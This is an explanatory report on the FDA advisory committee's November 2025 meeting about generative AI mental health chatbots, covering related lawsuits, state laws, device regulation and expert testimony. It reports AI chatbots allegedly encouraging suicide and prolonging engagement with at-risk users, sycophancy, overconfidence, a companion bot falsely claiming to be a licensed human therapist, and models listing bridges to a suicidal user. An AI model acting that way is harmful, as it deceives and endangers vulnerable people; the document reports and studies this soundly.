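# The FDA's November 2025 Advisory Committee Meeting on Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots

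## The lawsuits, the law and the scope of the meeting

On 6 November 2025 the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on digital health technology, met online for a day to discuss medical devices that use generative AI to diagnose or treat mental illness. In practice, these are mostly chatbots built on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies word by word. In its *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025), published that September, the FDA asked the committee about the devices' benefits, their health risks and how to reduce them, and the evidence that makers should gather before and after a device goes on sale. It asked because demand for mental health care in the United States was growing and there were too few providers.

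The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist and the chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, said in her first few sentences that the meeting was "not focused on broadly available generative AI platforms". It would deal with devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, according to the official transcript, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). That excluded ChatGPT and Character.AI, the two products over which bereaved families were then suing. Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that same day.

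The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The agency's commissioner or a designee picks the nine core voting members, and temporary members join depending on the topic. The four temporary members for this meeting were three psychiatrists and an executive of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing who works on substance use.

The committee had met once before, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to consider generative AI in medical devices of every kind. The FDA's briefing paper for the second meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), summarizes the members' advice from the first. They wanted makers to estimate how often a device produces false statements, to make plain to users that they are dealing with AI, and to watch for drift, a change in a system's performance over time. They also considered devices built on a foundation model,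 a general-purpose AI model that often belongs to another company. Many of the devices are built this way, and their makers may know little about how the model was trained. The model may also change quickly. The members advised that the less a maker can find out about the foundation model, the more it needs a strong plan for monitoring the device after sale.

### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first of the well-known lawsuits in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Character.AI let people chat with companion bots, most of them made by other users. Garcia alleged that her son killed himself shortly after a bot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him to, according to Reuters' *Google, AI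 firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026). Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its bots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground at such an early stage, and most of the claims went forward.

A court filing of 7 January 2026 recorded a settlement between Garcia and Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The most prominent case against a companion chatbot therefore ended without any finding on whether the chatbot contributed to the death. On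 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer under court supervision. The company referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" over the previous year, as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

The second case concerns a general-purpose assistant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. Fortune (2025) reported that the complaint alleges OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued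 engagement ahead of his safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the parents also allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI first expressed sympathy and, on the day of the filing, published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It answered the suit in court on 25 November 2025, nearly three weeks after the FDA's meeting, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can direct a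 user to help a hundred times and still continue the conversation each time. The parties dispute whether continuing was a defect and whether it affected the outcome.

Seven suits followed on 6 November, according to the court papers collected with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the order that later joined the cases. Four concern the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Joshua Enneking and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin sue over their own injuries, alleging that ChatGPT brought on delusions and, in the cases of Madden and Irwin, suicidal thoughts. The four suits over deaths also allege that OpenAI violated California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide.

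All seven plaintiffs, like the Raines, blame the GPT-4o version of the product for harms in or after April 2025 and argue that its design made it dangerous. They point to its stored memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its tendency to flatter and agree with the user (known as sycophancy), and its constant availability. Their lawyers contend that such features can lead people to treat a chatbot as a therapist or a close friend. The lawyers expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case.

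OpenAI supported bringing the cases together before one judge. The Raines, whose suit was the oldest, opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California granted the request for 12 cases and paused all of them until a coordinating judge took over. The proceeding is based in San Francisco, according to *Case Update*, a notice from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the firms that represent plaintiffs.

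The litigation was still growing in late 2026. On 14 October, four more people or families sued in San Francisco, and their lawyers expected those suits to join the coordinated group. The attorneys general of eight states filed their own suits against OpenAI the same day (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not.

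Several states had also passed laws on these chatbots before the committee met. A Utah law in force from May 2025 required suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI, and limited what suppliers may do with users' data. Nevada barred companies from representing that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. New York and California required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, the day before the FDA's meeting, and California's on 1 January 2026. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered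 seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companion chatbot laws and the commission's inquiry dealt with products more like those in the lawsuits than anything on the committee's agenda.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

The FDA's power over software depends on the legal definition of a device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. An article also counts if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. A device must not achieve its main purpose by chemical action, which separates devices from drugs. Software can meet this definition without hardware of its own.

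The most important word is "intended". The FDA defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for a product's labelling, and it infers that intent from what they say about the product and how they design and distribute it. A company's own claims therefore carry great weight, but in principle a disclaimer does not settle the matter if the product's design and distribution contradict it.

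Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a device. A program for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to any disease or condition. Under a companion policy, the FDA also does not review general wellness products, which are low-risk products for healthy living that make no claim to treat a disease. Most mental health apps in the app stores present themselves as wellness products. The agency concedes in its briefing paper that the mixture of wellness apps and medical devices confuses users, who may not know which is which.

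Some software falls between the exempt products and the regulated ones. It meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it, a practice called enforcement discretion. The agency's example is an app that offers patients with a diagnosed anxiety disorder a "skill of the day", a behavioural technique to use when they feel anxious. The healthy-lifestyle exclusion does not cover the app because it is meant to help with an illness, but little harm follows if the technique fails. The FDA takes the same approach to software that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction.

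Suppose that a company builds a chatbot that asks about the user's day, teaches breathing exercises and suggests ways to question a gloomy thought. The company first sells it as a help with everyday stress. The advertising names no disease, and the chatbot does not screen for one. It is very probably not a medical device. Gioia Guerrieri, a psychiatrist at the FDA, gave the committee a similar example of software that the agency does not regulate, an app with daily motivational tips for reducing stress. The company can sell its chatbot without showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

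Now suppose the company advertises the same chatbot, with no change to the software, as a treatment for major depressive disorder, the formal diagnosis for what most people call depression. Treating a disease falls within the definition of a device, so the chatbot is now a device. Enforcement discretion is hard to justify because the chatbot might miss the signs of a suicidal crisis or give advice that lets the illness get worse, both hazards that FDA staff named at the meeting. Guerrieri's example of a fully regulated product was an app that delivers computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. Such an app needs premarket review, in which the FDA examines its safety and effectiveness before sale.

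A depressed person faces much the same danger from the stress version as from the other. Witnesses at the meeting disputed where to draw the line between wellness and treatment.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside device regulation for a related reason. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any task, and many people confide in it as they would in a therapist, but the statute's test is the company's intent, not the user's. Design is also evidence of intent, which is an argument for a broader reading, and the plaintiffs in California say that the chatbot's memory and imitation of empathy were deliberate choices. But showing that a company built a product for people to confide in falls well short of showing that it built one to treat a disease. A product liability court can consider whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and whether the maker gave adequate warning, whatever the product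 was for. The same chatbot could therefore be the subject of a dozen lawsuits and still be off the agenda of a meeting about medical devices.

### Three routes to market

A company needs FDA authorization before selling a chatbot that is a medical device, unless the device is low-risk. There are three routes to authorization, and which one applies depends on the device's risk and whether a similar device is already on the market.

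The 510(k) pathway is for devices of low to moderate risk. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where needed, performance tests. De Novo classification is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA weighs the probable benefits against the probable risks and may set special controls for the new type of device, such as clinical testing, software validation and warnings on the label. High-risk devices go through premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison with an older product.

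The first De Novo decision for a type of device affects later developers because it creates a category. Canvas Dx, software that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children, went through De Novo, and in 2021 the FDA created a regulation for devices of its type. By November 2025 that category had two authorised products.

The nearest existing category for a therapy chatbot is computerised behavioural therapy. Pamela Scott, who leads the FDA team that reviews psychiatric treatment devices, told the committee that the digital treatments authorised so far had mostly been cleared as additions to usual care and that none of them used AI. A chatbot that conducts therapy by itself would differ from them in both purpose and technology, so 510(k) clearance looks difficult for the first one. De Novo seems the likelier route if the FDA judges the risk to be moderate, and premarket approval if it does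 not. The first developer to apply would have to work out with the agency what evidence is enough.

All three routes rest on the assumption that the product on sale is the one the FDA examined, which fits language models badly. The agency deals with this mainly through the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes certain future changes in its application, the FDA authorises them together with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without a new submission for each. Congress clarified the agency's authority to do this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance in August 2025.

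A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes, such as retraining the algorithm on additional data. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. Finally, it assesses their benefits and risks, individually and together, and explains how it will limit the risks. The maker of a therapy chatbot might use such a plan to improve how the software recognises a crisis, if the maker can specify in advance what it will change and what test the new version must pass.

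That condition may be hard to meet. Guerrieri asked the committee how specific a plan can be, given the nature of generative AI, and what limits should apply to automatic updates. She also asked how users would learn that an automatic update had taken place. When the foundation model belongs to another company, the device maker may not control when the model changes or how. A plan made in advance covers changes that the maker foresees, so monitoring after sale would have to catch unforeseen changes in the underlying model.

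By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. It had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices based on non-AI technologies, most of them available only on prescription. The briefing paper also contains the broader statement that none of the 1,200 had any mental health use, but this is hard to reconcile with its own list of digital mental health devices. That list includes autism aids, and one of them, Canvas Dx, relies on machine learning. The narrower statement about generative AI is therefore safer. Because the FDA had no authorised product to examine, it asked the committee to assess a hypothetical one, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder.

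## What the witnesses told the committee

Eight invited speakers from outside the FDA addressed the committee, and 16 public presentations took up two hours of the morning. Ami Bhatt had said that general-purpose chatbots were outside the meeting's focus, but many witnesses discussed them because those are the ones people in distress already use. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a survey in which 49% of respondents with mental health problems used language models for therapeutic advice.

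Several witnesses had a financial stake in the subject. The FDA asks guest speakers to disclose conflicts of interest but does not screen for them. According to the FDA's transcript, an official announced that one guest speaker, Nicholas Jacobson, had reported relevant interests in the chatbot Therabot and the company Spring Health. Patricia Arean, a clinical researcher and former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, then disclosed in her talk that she was a paid consultant to Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot.

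### Whether a chatbot can treat mental illness

Jacobson, an associate professor at Dartmouth, presented the best evidence that a generative AI chatbot can work. His team began work on Therabot in 2019, and its first two models failed. The team trained the first on conversations from online mental health forums. When they typed that they felt depressed and did not want to get out of bed, the model replied that it just wanted its life to be over. They trained the second on transcripts of psychotherapy training videos. It copied therapists' mannerisms, such as "Mm-hmm. Go on", and blamed the user's mother even when the user had not mentioned parents. About one in ten of its replies was clinically appropriate.

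The team then wrote its own training dialogues, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits. Jacobson said that the share of good replies rose to about 85% and that the project has taken more than 100,000 hours of work.

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the results of the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, under the title *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Through advertisements on Meta's platforms, they recruited 210 adults who had major depressive disorder or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of the participants access to Therabot (Psychiatric News, 2025) and put the rest on a waiting list. The treatment lasted four weeks, with a follow-up at eight weeks.

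Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among Therabot's users, anxiety by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Those figures compare users with their own earlier scores. People on a waiting list often improve too, so the chatbot's effect is the difference in improvement between the two groups. Jacobson told the committee this difference was large but did not give a number. Participants also kept using Therabot, for six hours on average, which is unusual. Bradley Karlin, who works on behavioural health at a federal research agency, said only 4% of people who try a digital mental health product are still using it two weeks later.

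Staff read every message between the participants and Therabot in near real time. If separate risk-classification software detected danger, a crisis button flashed and directed the user to emergency services and hotlines. A psychologist or psychiatrist followed up when a participant mentioned suicidal thoughts. Staff also had to step in when Therabot answered questions about medical symptoms, which the team had not planned for.

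John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, said he could not find a written safety plan in the paper. He also could not find an explanation of the risk classifier, and he did not see how anyone could use the system on a larger scale without it. The trial tested a chatbot monitored by clinicians, so a company that sold the chatbot alone would be selling a different treatment.

Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was "no high-quality evidence" that generative AI models can deliver mental health care. She asked for studies with larger samples, appropriate controls and standardised measures. She did not name Therabot. Her statement is defensible if "high-quality" means a large trial in which the comparison group also gets some treatment or attention, but it is too strong if a single randomised trial is enough. The American Psychological Association, a separate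 body with the same initials, sent its own speaker, Vaile Wright.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, pointed out that depression ebbs and flows without treatment, so researchers running a trial with no control group would credit the chatbot with recoveries that would have happened anyway. A waiting-list control group solves that problem, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and no clinician is reading their messages. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of hope and attention.

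Torous raised a similar objection to the evidence on older digital tools. Caroline Pearson presented a review by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that assesses digital health products for insurers, employers and health systems. The review drew on 103 studies of products for mild to moderate depression and anxiety. Among people who had not been in treatment, self-guided programmes produced a clinically meaningful improvement, which for depression meant at least five points on a standard questionnaire. Among people already receiving therapy or medication, the programmes added a meaningful benefit only when a clinician guided their use.

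Torous objected that many of these studies compared the tools with doing nothing, and said that walking would also count as an effective treatment by that standard. Pearson answered that the results did not differ consistently by type of control group, and that the tools help most when a person would otherwise get no care.

Her second point is a fair defence of the waiting list, because many people would realistically get no care otherwise. The defence is weaker for a chatbot because the same people can already use ChatGPT, so the maker of a therapy chatbot ought to show that its product works better. Arean said the comparison should depend on what the maker claims. A chatbot offered as a substitute for therapy should be shown to work about as well as therapy, while one offered as an improvement on waiting may only need to beat a waiting list. She also warned that samples recruited through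 social media are becoming untrustworthy, and she suggested about three months of follow-up. The Therabot trial recruited through social media and followed participants for less time than she suggested.

Stricter comparisons are feasible. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a two-week, double-blind trial of two versions of the chatbot Woebot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. FDA staff had asked the committee how to blind a chatbot study, and one way is by comparing the chatbot with another one.

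### How the chatbots fail

Anthony Becker, a Navy psychiatrist who has also worked for companies that evaluate medical AI, described two weaknesses of language models. One is sycophancy, which the plaintiffs in California also complain about. He traced it to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate well. Telling people what they already believe tends to earn high ratings. In research Becker cited, a model could abandon a correct factual claim if a user objected strongly enough.

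Sycophancy is especially harmful in therapy. Cognitive behavioural therapists have to question what their patients believe, and a chatbot that agrees with a depressed person's view of themselves may reinforce it. Andrew Trister, the chief medical and scientific officer of Verily, said that some sycophancy is "almost required by design" in consumer products but would do harm in a clinic. If he is right, fixing errors will not remove it from general-purpose chatbots, because companies benefit commercially from making them agreeable.

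The other weakness is that models are poor at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Becker described an experiment by Maxime Griot and colleagues, who altered a standard set of medical exam questions. Some questions no longer had a correct answer among the choices, and others were malformed or asked about organs that do not exist. The models' scores dropped sharply, but most models still gave their answers the highest confidence rating. The best ones showed early signs of matching their confidence to their accuracy, and Becker called the problem a moving target. The problem worried him because psychiatrists spend so much of their time managing uncertainty.

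Agnew and Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, showed examples of such failures in conversation. Agnew showed chatbots on OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI platforms that presented themselves as therapists. When a user asked a companion chatbot called Nomi whether it was a licensed human therapist, it said yes.

Ong then outlined a study of stigma and inappropriate responses that he and Agnew had published that spring with Jared Moore and others. The researchers wrote prompts that simulated situations common in therapy, including obsessive-compulsive behaviour, suicidal thoughts, mania, delusions and hallucinations. They gave these to a range of language models and to therapy bots from an app store. The models did very poorly on delusions and suicidal thoughts. When a simulated user claimed to be dead, a model responded as if this were true. When another asked where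 to find tall bridges nearby, models listed some.

Tests like these prove that a failure can happen, but they do not measure how often it happens to real users. Ong told the committee that nobody has a clear picture of that. Developers have since replaced the leading models of early 2025, so the study is weak evidence about how a current model would answer the question about bridges. Its method is still useful, because a developer could put the same dangerous prompts to every new version before release.

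Other witnesses worried more about patients becoming attached to chatbots than about individual answers. Bethany Russell, a counsellor who also creates mental health apps, said she had treated patients who fell in love with a chatbot, and others who changed their medication on a chatbot's advice without telling their doctor. Becker described patients who wanted closer relationships but talked to chatbots so much that they stopped going out to meet people.

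Bhatt asked whether it would help to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Jacobson said that Therabot has "bot" in its name and a robot as its avatar for that reason. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, doubted that people pay attention to such reminders and suggested barring algorithms from some tasks. Jacobson replied that every form of psychotherapy depends on a bond between patient and therapist, and that a chatbot without one would not work.

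His trial partly supports him, since participants rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. But the plaintiffs in California describe a similar bond as part of what made ChatGPT dangerous. To judge whether attachment is a benefit or a hazard, a regulator would need to know whether the chatbot used it to help the patient get better or to keep the patient talking.

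### The line between wellness and treatment

Derrick Hull, a clinical psychologist who leads research and development at Slingshot AI, defended the FDA's current approach to wellness products. His company makes Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, which it presents as a wellness product. Hull argued that good design keeps the risk low. The company tells users before they download Ash that it does not treat clinical disorders. The app repeats this if they ask for a diagnosis, and directs them to human help in a crisis. He asked the committee to tell the FDA that generative AI wellness products can be low-risk and do not need prescriptive new rules.

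Hull cited a ten-week study of Ash in which 72% of users reported less loneliness and 75% felt more connected to other people. He mentioned no control group, so Zuckerman's point about natural recovery applies here too. He also said that during the COVID-19 pandemic the FDA relaxed its rules for low-risk mental health software, on condition of clear labelling, and that no major adverse events followed. But that policy began well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the good record of that period's apps is weak evidence about a chatbot that composes a new reply to every message.

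Zuckerman criticized the line between wellness products and those the FDA regulates. Wellness products are supposed to help with ordinary difficulties such as poor coping skills, but she said people with those difficulties, especially adolescents, can suddenly and unpredictably become suicidal while the product is still classed as a wellness product. The best reply is that regulating every chatbot and wellness product would leave the FDA less time for products that claim to treat serious illness. Zuckerman herself said the agency lacks the staff to regulate them all.

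Sneha Dave, who runs Generation Patient, an organisation for young adults with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. She argued that these products serve as mental health support, whatever the companies claim. She also asked whether changing a user's emotions or behaviour might count as affecting a function of the body, which could bring companions within the legal definition of a device.

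Such a broad reading of the law would also cover a sad film or a video game. Dave's evidence for effects on the brain came from recordings of people using AI assistance, and she acknowledged that the study was not about companions. Her evidence from the companies' own marketing was stronger. She said one company claimed its companion helped with social anxiety, a recognised disorder. The FDA could treat such a claim as evidence of intended use without reinterpreting the law.

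Wright, of the American Psychological Association, described the problem as a gap between what companies say a product is for and how people use it. She proposed a public list of the products the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to regulate. Andy Molnar, who works in digital health policy and spoke for himself, suggested that even low-risk apps carry a standard label stating their purpose, evidence and limits. These measures would help a careful buyer but would not test whether an unregulated chatbot is safe.

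Jacobson warned that when the FDA regulates products by their claims, a company can avoid scrutiny by not claiming to treat anyone, and then has less reason to build in a proven therapy. The FDA examines the few developers who say they are treating an illness, while most people get support from products that make no such claim. Jacobson has an interest in lighter rules for products like his, but the incentive he described is real, and it is also a reason to examine the unregulated products more closely.

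### Who should test the chatbots

Leo Celi and Almog Hilel, researchers at MIT, wanted outsiders to do much of the testing. When a company releases a general-purpose model, independent researchers start evaluating it immediately. They cannot do the same with mental health chatbots, Hilel said, because the makers offer no interface for it and their terms of service forbid large-scale automated testing. He and Celi proposed that makers provide an interface so researchers could test how the chatbots respond to simulated patients, such as one with early signs of schizophrenia.

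Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, asked how the testing would protect someone who was being harmed at that moment. Hilel explained that it was a laboratory test, which also meant it raised no privacy problem. Outside testers could find a dangerous response before a patient received it, but someone else would still have to monitor real conversations.

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted more evidence before approval. His written *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) called for large randomised trials with strong comparison groups, data on drift before a product goes on sale, and the highest risk class as the default. He told the committee that the FDA too often lets a product through and promises to study it later. Zuckerman doubted that anyone could evaluate a product that changes all the time, and asked how long-term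 studies of one would work.

Jacobson drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, proposing that the FDA review developers' methods rather than each product in detail. He said that with detailed product reviews, the approved version would be obsolete by the time patients got it. Under his proposal, developers would have experts test every update, and the FDA would audit the process from time to time. He acknowledged that Pre-Cert, the agency's earlier experiment with certifying companies, had run into complications.

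His proposal deals with the speed of change better than Abrams's, but it would have companies judge products they want to sell. It also depends on records that an auditor can check, and Torous's search for a safety plan in the Therabot paper suggests that even a careful academic team may not publish enough of these records.

Trister thought the field first needed a common vocabulary, and borrowed one from self-driving cars. Verily's parent company, Alphabet, also owns the robotaxi company Waymo. In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers defined six levels of driving automation. At the lowest three, a person drives with varying amounts of help, and at the upper three, the car increasingly drives itself. Trister sketched a similar progression for health chatbots. Those at the low end would coach people on everyday choices, those in the middle would assist clinicians, and those at the high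 end would assess symptoms and make care decisions by themselves.

The levels would make it easier to state how much a clinician supervises a chatbot. But the analogy with cars fails at the bottom of the scale. A car at the lowest levels always has a human driver, while Trister's wellness coach can talk to the user with no clinician present. If the user becomes suicidal, the coach is handling an emergency alone, a risk that its low level doesn't reflect.

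### Who answers for harm

Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, said that speakers kept using the word "accountability" without explaining it. She asked whether the maker, the clinician or the patient would be responsible once authorised chatbots were in use.

Jacobson said developers should be held responsible when their tool directly causes harm, though he found responsibility harder to assign when another company buys the tool and misuses it. He also cautioned against demanding perfection, since human therapists make mistakes too. Trister said the risk now falls in practice on whoever deploys the software, such as a hospital, because technology developers have no equivalent of malpractice insurance. He expected buyers to want a promise that someone else would cover their losses. Trainum had earlier complained that doctors bear too much of the responsibility, and wanted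 regulators to shift it to developers before products reach the market.

Chase Chick, the chief executive of Gray Sky AI, which sells a mental health app, preferred to rely on professional licences. At his company, a licensed counsellor steps in when a user mentions child abuse or a threat to themselves or others. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist on the committee, asked what would stop a company with a million users from hiring only one counsellor. Chick answered that there should be enough counsellors for the users, and that counsellors who could not cope should be held to account under their licences. This would punish counsellors for a company's decision to hire too few of them.

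Abrams said that once the FDA has authorised a device, an injured person finds it harder to sue the maker, which can use the agency's decision as a defence even if the decision was unsound. He noted that the current lawsuits over chatbots were possible because the products are unregulated. On his account, bringing ChatGPT or Character.AI under the FDA could protect future users but weaken the claims of people already harmed by those products, unless the agency's review was rigorous enough to justify the protection it gave the companies.

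## How the committee judged the FDA's hypothetical therapy chatbot

In its written questions to the committee, the FDA (2025) described a hypothetical patient with major depressive disorder who is intermittently tearful because of growing stress. The patient has always refused therapy but is willing to try software. The hypothetical product is a large language model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. Clinicians prescribe it to adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy, and the patients use it alone at home.

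The FDA then changed the scenario. First, the maker wants to sell the chatbot over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis. Next, the chatbot both diagnoses and treats depression without a clinician, and then it does so for several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the FDA asked how the members' answers would change for patients aged 21 and under.

The committee did not vote on any version. According to the FDA's transcript, Bhatt summed up the discussion after each group of questions and asked the agency's officials if they had questions, and each time they said no. The agency later released two accounts of the day, the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) and the signed minutes, titled *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Both often state that the committee "agreed" on a point, which can mean just that a few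 members made it and nobody objected.

### The prescription version

Before anyone discussed benefits, Wayne Goodman, who chairs the psychiatry department at Baylor College of Medicine, asked whether a clinician would still be looking after this patient. David McMullen, who heads the FDA office that reviews these devices, said yes, and much of what members then accepted depended on that answer.

Committee members expected the chatbot mainly to bring help sooner. Jessica Jackson said that someone with occasional tearfulness might wait a long time for an appointment, and that a chatbot could support them in the meantime and leave more appointments for people who are more seriously ill. She also thought it could supplement the 988 crisis line, which can be slow to answer. That benefit is less certain, because witnesses had told the committee the same morning that language models respond badly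 to suicidal users.

Joyce Ho, a computer scientist at Emory University, expected a chatbot to adapt to each patient's needs and culture. Thomas Maddox was excited by the record of therapy conversations it would create. Nobody routinely collects what therapists and patients say to each other, so researchers could use this record to learn much more about which treatments work. But he wanted clinicians to control it, because technology companies have different incentives.

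Philip Rutherford of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing thought that, with appropriate controls, something was better than nothing. Omer Liran agreed only if the benefits outweighed the risks. John Torous doubted that anyone could weigh them yet. A chatbot might relieve symptoms, he said, but nobody knew how its effect compared with that of medication, walking or a conversation with an ordinary bot. He proposed starting from the worst case, in which someone dies because of wrong information, and requiring proof that each chatbot does not lead to that outcome.

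Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, objected that the FDA was considering another app as a remedy for a mental health crisis that smartphone apps had helped cause. He estimated that 20 million Americans have major depressive disorder, so millions might use the chatbot with little oversight. A company could design it to hold their attention or to promote medicines they did not need.

Jackson worried that software that checks only for a suicidal crisis could miss a patient who self-injures without wanting to die, or one who describes distress in slang. She also asked whether the developer or the health system would own the conversations, since patients might reveal things they want kept private.

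Members wanted several safeguards. Before prescribing the chatbot, Goodman would check for substance use and for medical causes of depression, such as thyroid disease. Melissa Clarkson wanted patient and clinician to agree in advance on what the patient would do when they needed a person, since someone in distress may not be able to act on a hotline number that suddenly appears on the screen. Goodman also wanted regular reports from both the software and the patient. When he refers someone to a therapist, he usually knows the therapist and expects to hear if things go badly.

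Jackson asked for a button that would connect the patient to a human with a single tap. She specified that the developer should provide that help, so that it would not depend on publicly funded phone lines. Bhatt, summarizing aloud, said more vaguely that the developer should help create the service. In the 24-hour summary, developers "could consider" a button leading to additional support such as emergency services. A company could follow that version by linking to a public hotline, which Jackson had wanted to avoid.

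With these safeguards, members were open to a prescription chatbot for adults. But it would have more supervision than the one in the FDA's scenario, which the patient uses independently.

### What a trial would have to show

People in psychiatric trials often improve on a placebo. According to the FDA's briefing paper, trials of these devices therefore usually give the control group a product that matches the real one in everything except the therapy. Participants should not be able to tell which one they have.

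Dorsey said a waiting list was not an adequate control. He suggested giving both groups a basic app with advice on exercise and spending less time on the phone, and adding the chatbot for only one group. Goodman proposed a control chatbot that offers only relaxation exercises and support. Torous wanted several comparisons, including no treatment, a mindfulness app and a chatbot that talks about the weather. Goodman's control and Torous's weather chatbot would probably hide participants' group assignment better than Dorsey's app.

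Beating no treatment would show that the product helps, beating the weather chatbot would show that the therapy adds a benefit beyond conversation alone, and beating the mindfulness app would show that patients need something more elaborate than what they can already get. The minutes report support for comparators "beyond wait-list controls", while the 24-hour summary says only that waiting lists "may not be ideal".

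Members also wanted to measure more than the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on which patients rate their own depression symptoms. Jackson said it could not distinguish depression from other disorders with similar symptoms. Torous preferred to measure whether patients could again do the things that matter to them, perhaps with data from phones and wearables, and Dorsey suggested counting steps. Liran wanted researchers to look for side effects that most studies ignore, such as isolation, lost friendships and psychosis linked to AI use. In a trial that relied on the questionnaire, a patient whose score improved would count as a success even if the chatbot had replaced their friends.

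Jackson also asked for the false negative rate, the share of real emergencies that the chatbot fails to recognise, though the example she gave was a false alarm. A maker would need to report the false alarm rate too, since a chatbot that raised the alarm in every conversation would miss no emergencies but would overwhelm the people answering the alarms.

She also asked makers to exclude as few people as possible from their trials. Companies often leave out patients with several disorders or severe symptoms because this makes a good result easier to get, but those patients will use the product once it is on sale. They are also the patients an untested chatbot could harm most, which makes including them risky. Dorsey's proposal to test the chatbot under a clinician's supervision before testing it alone would reduce that risk.

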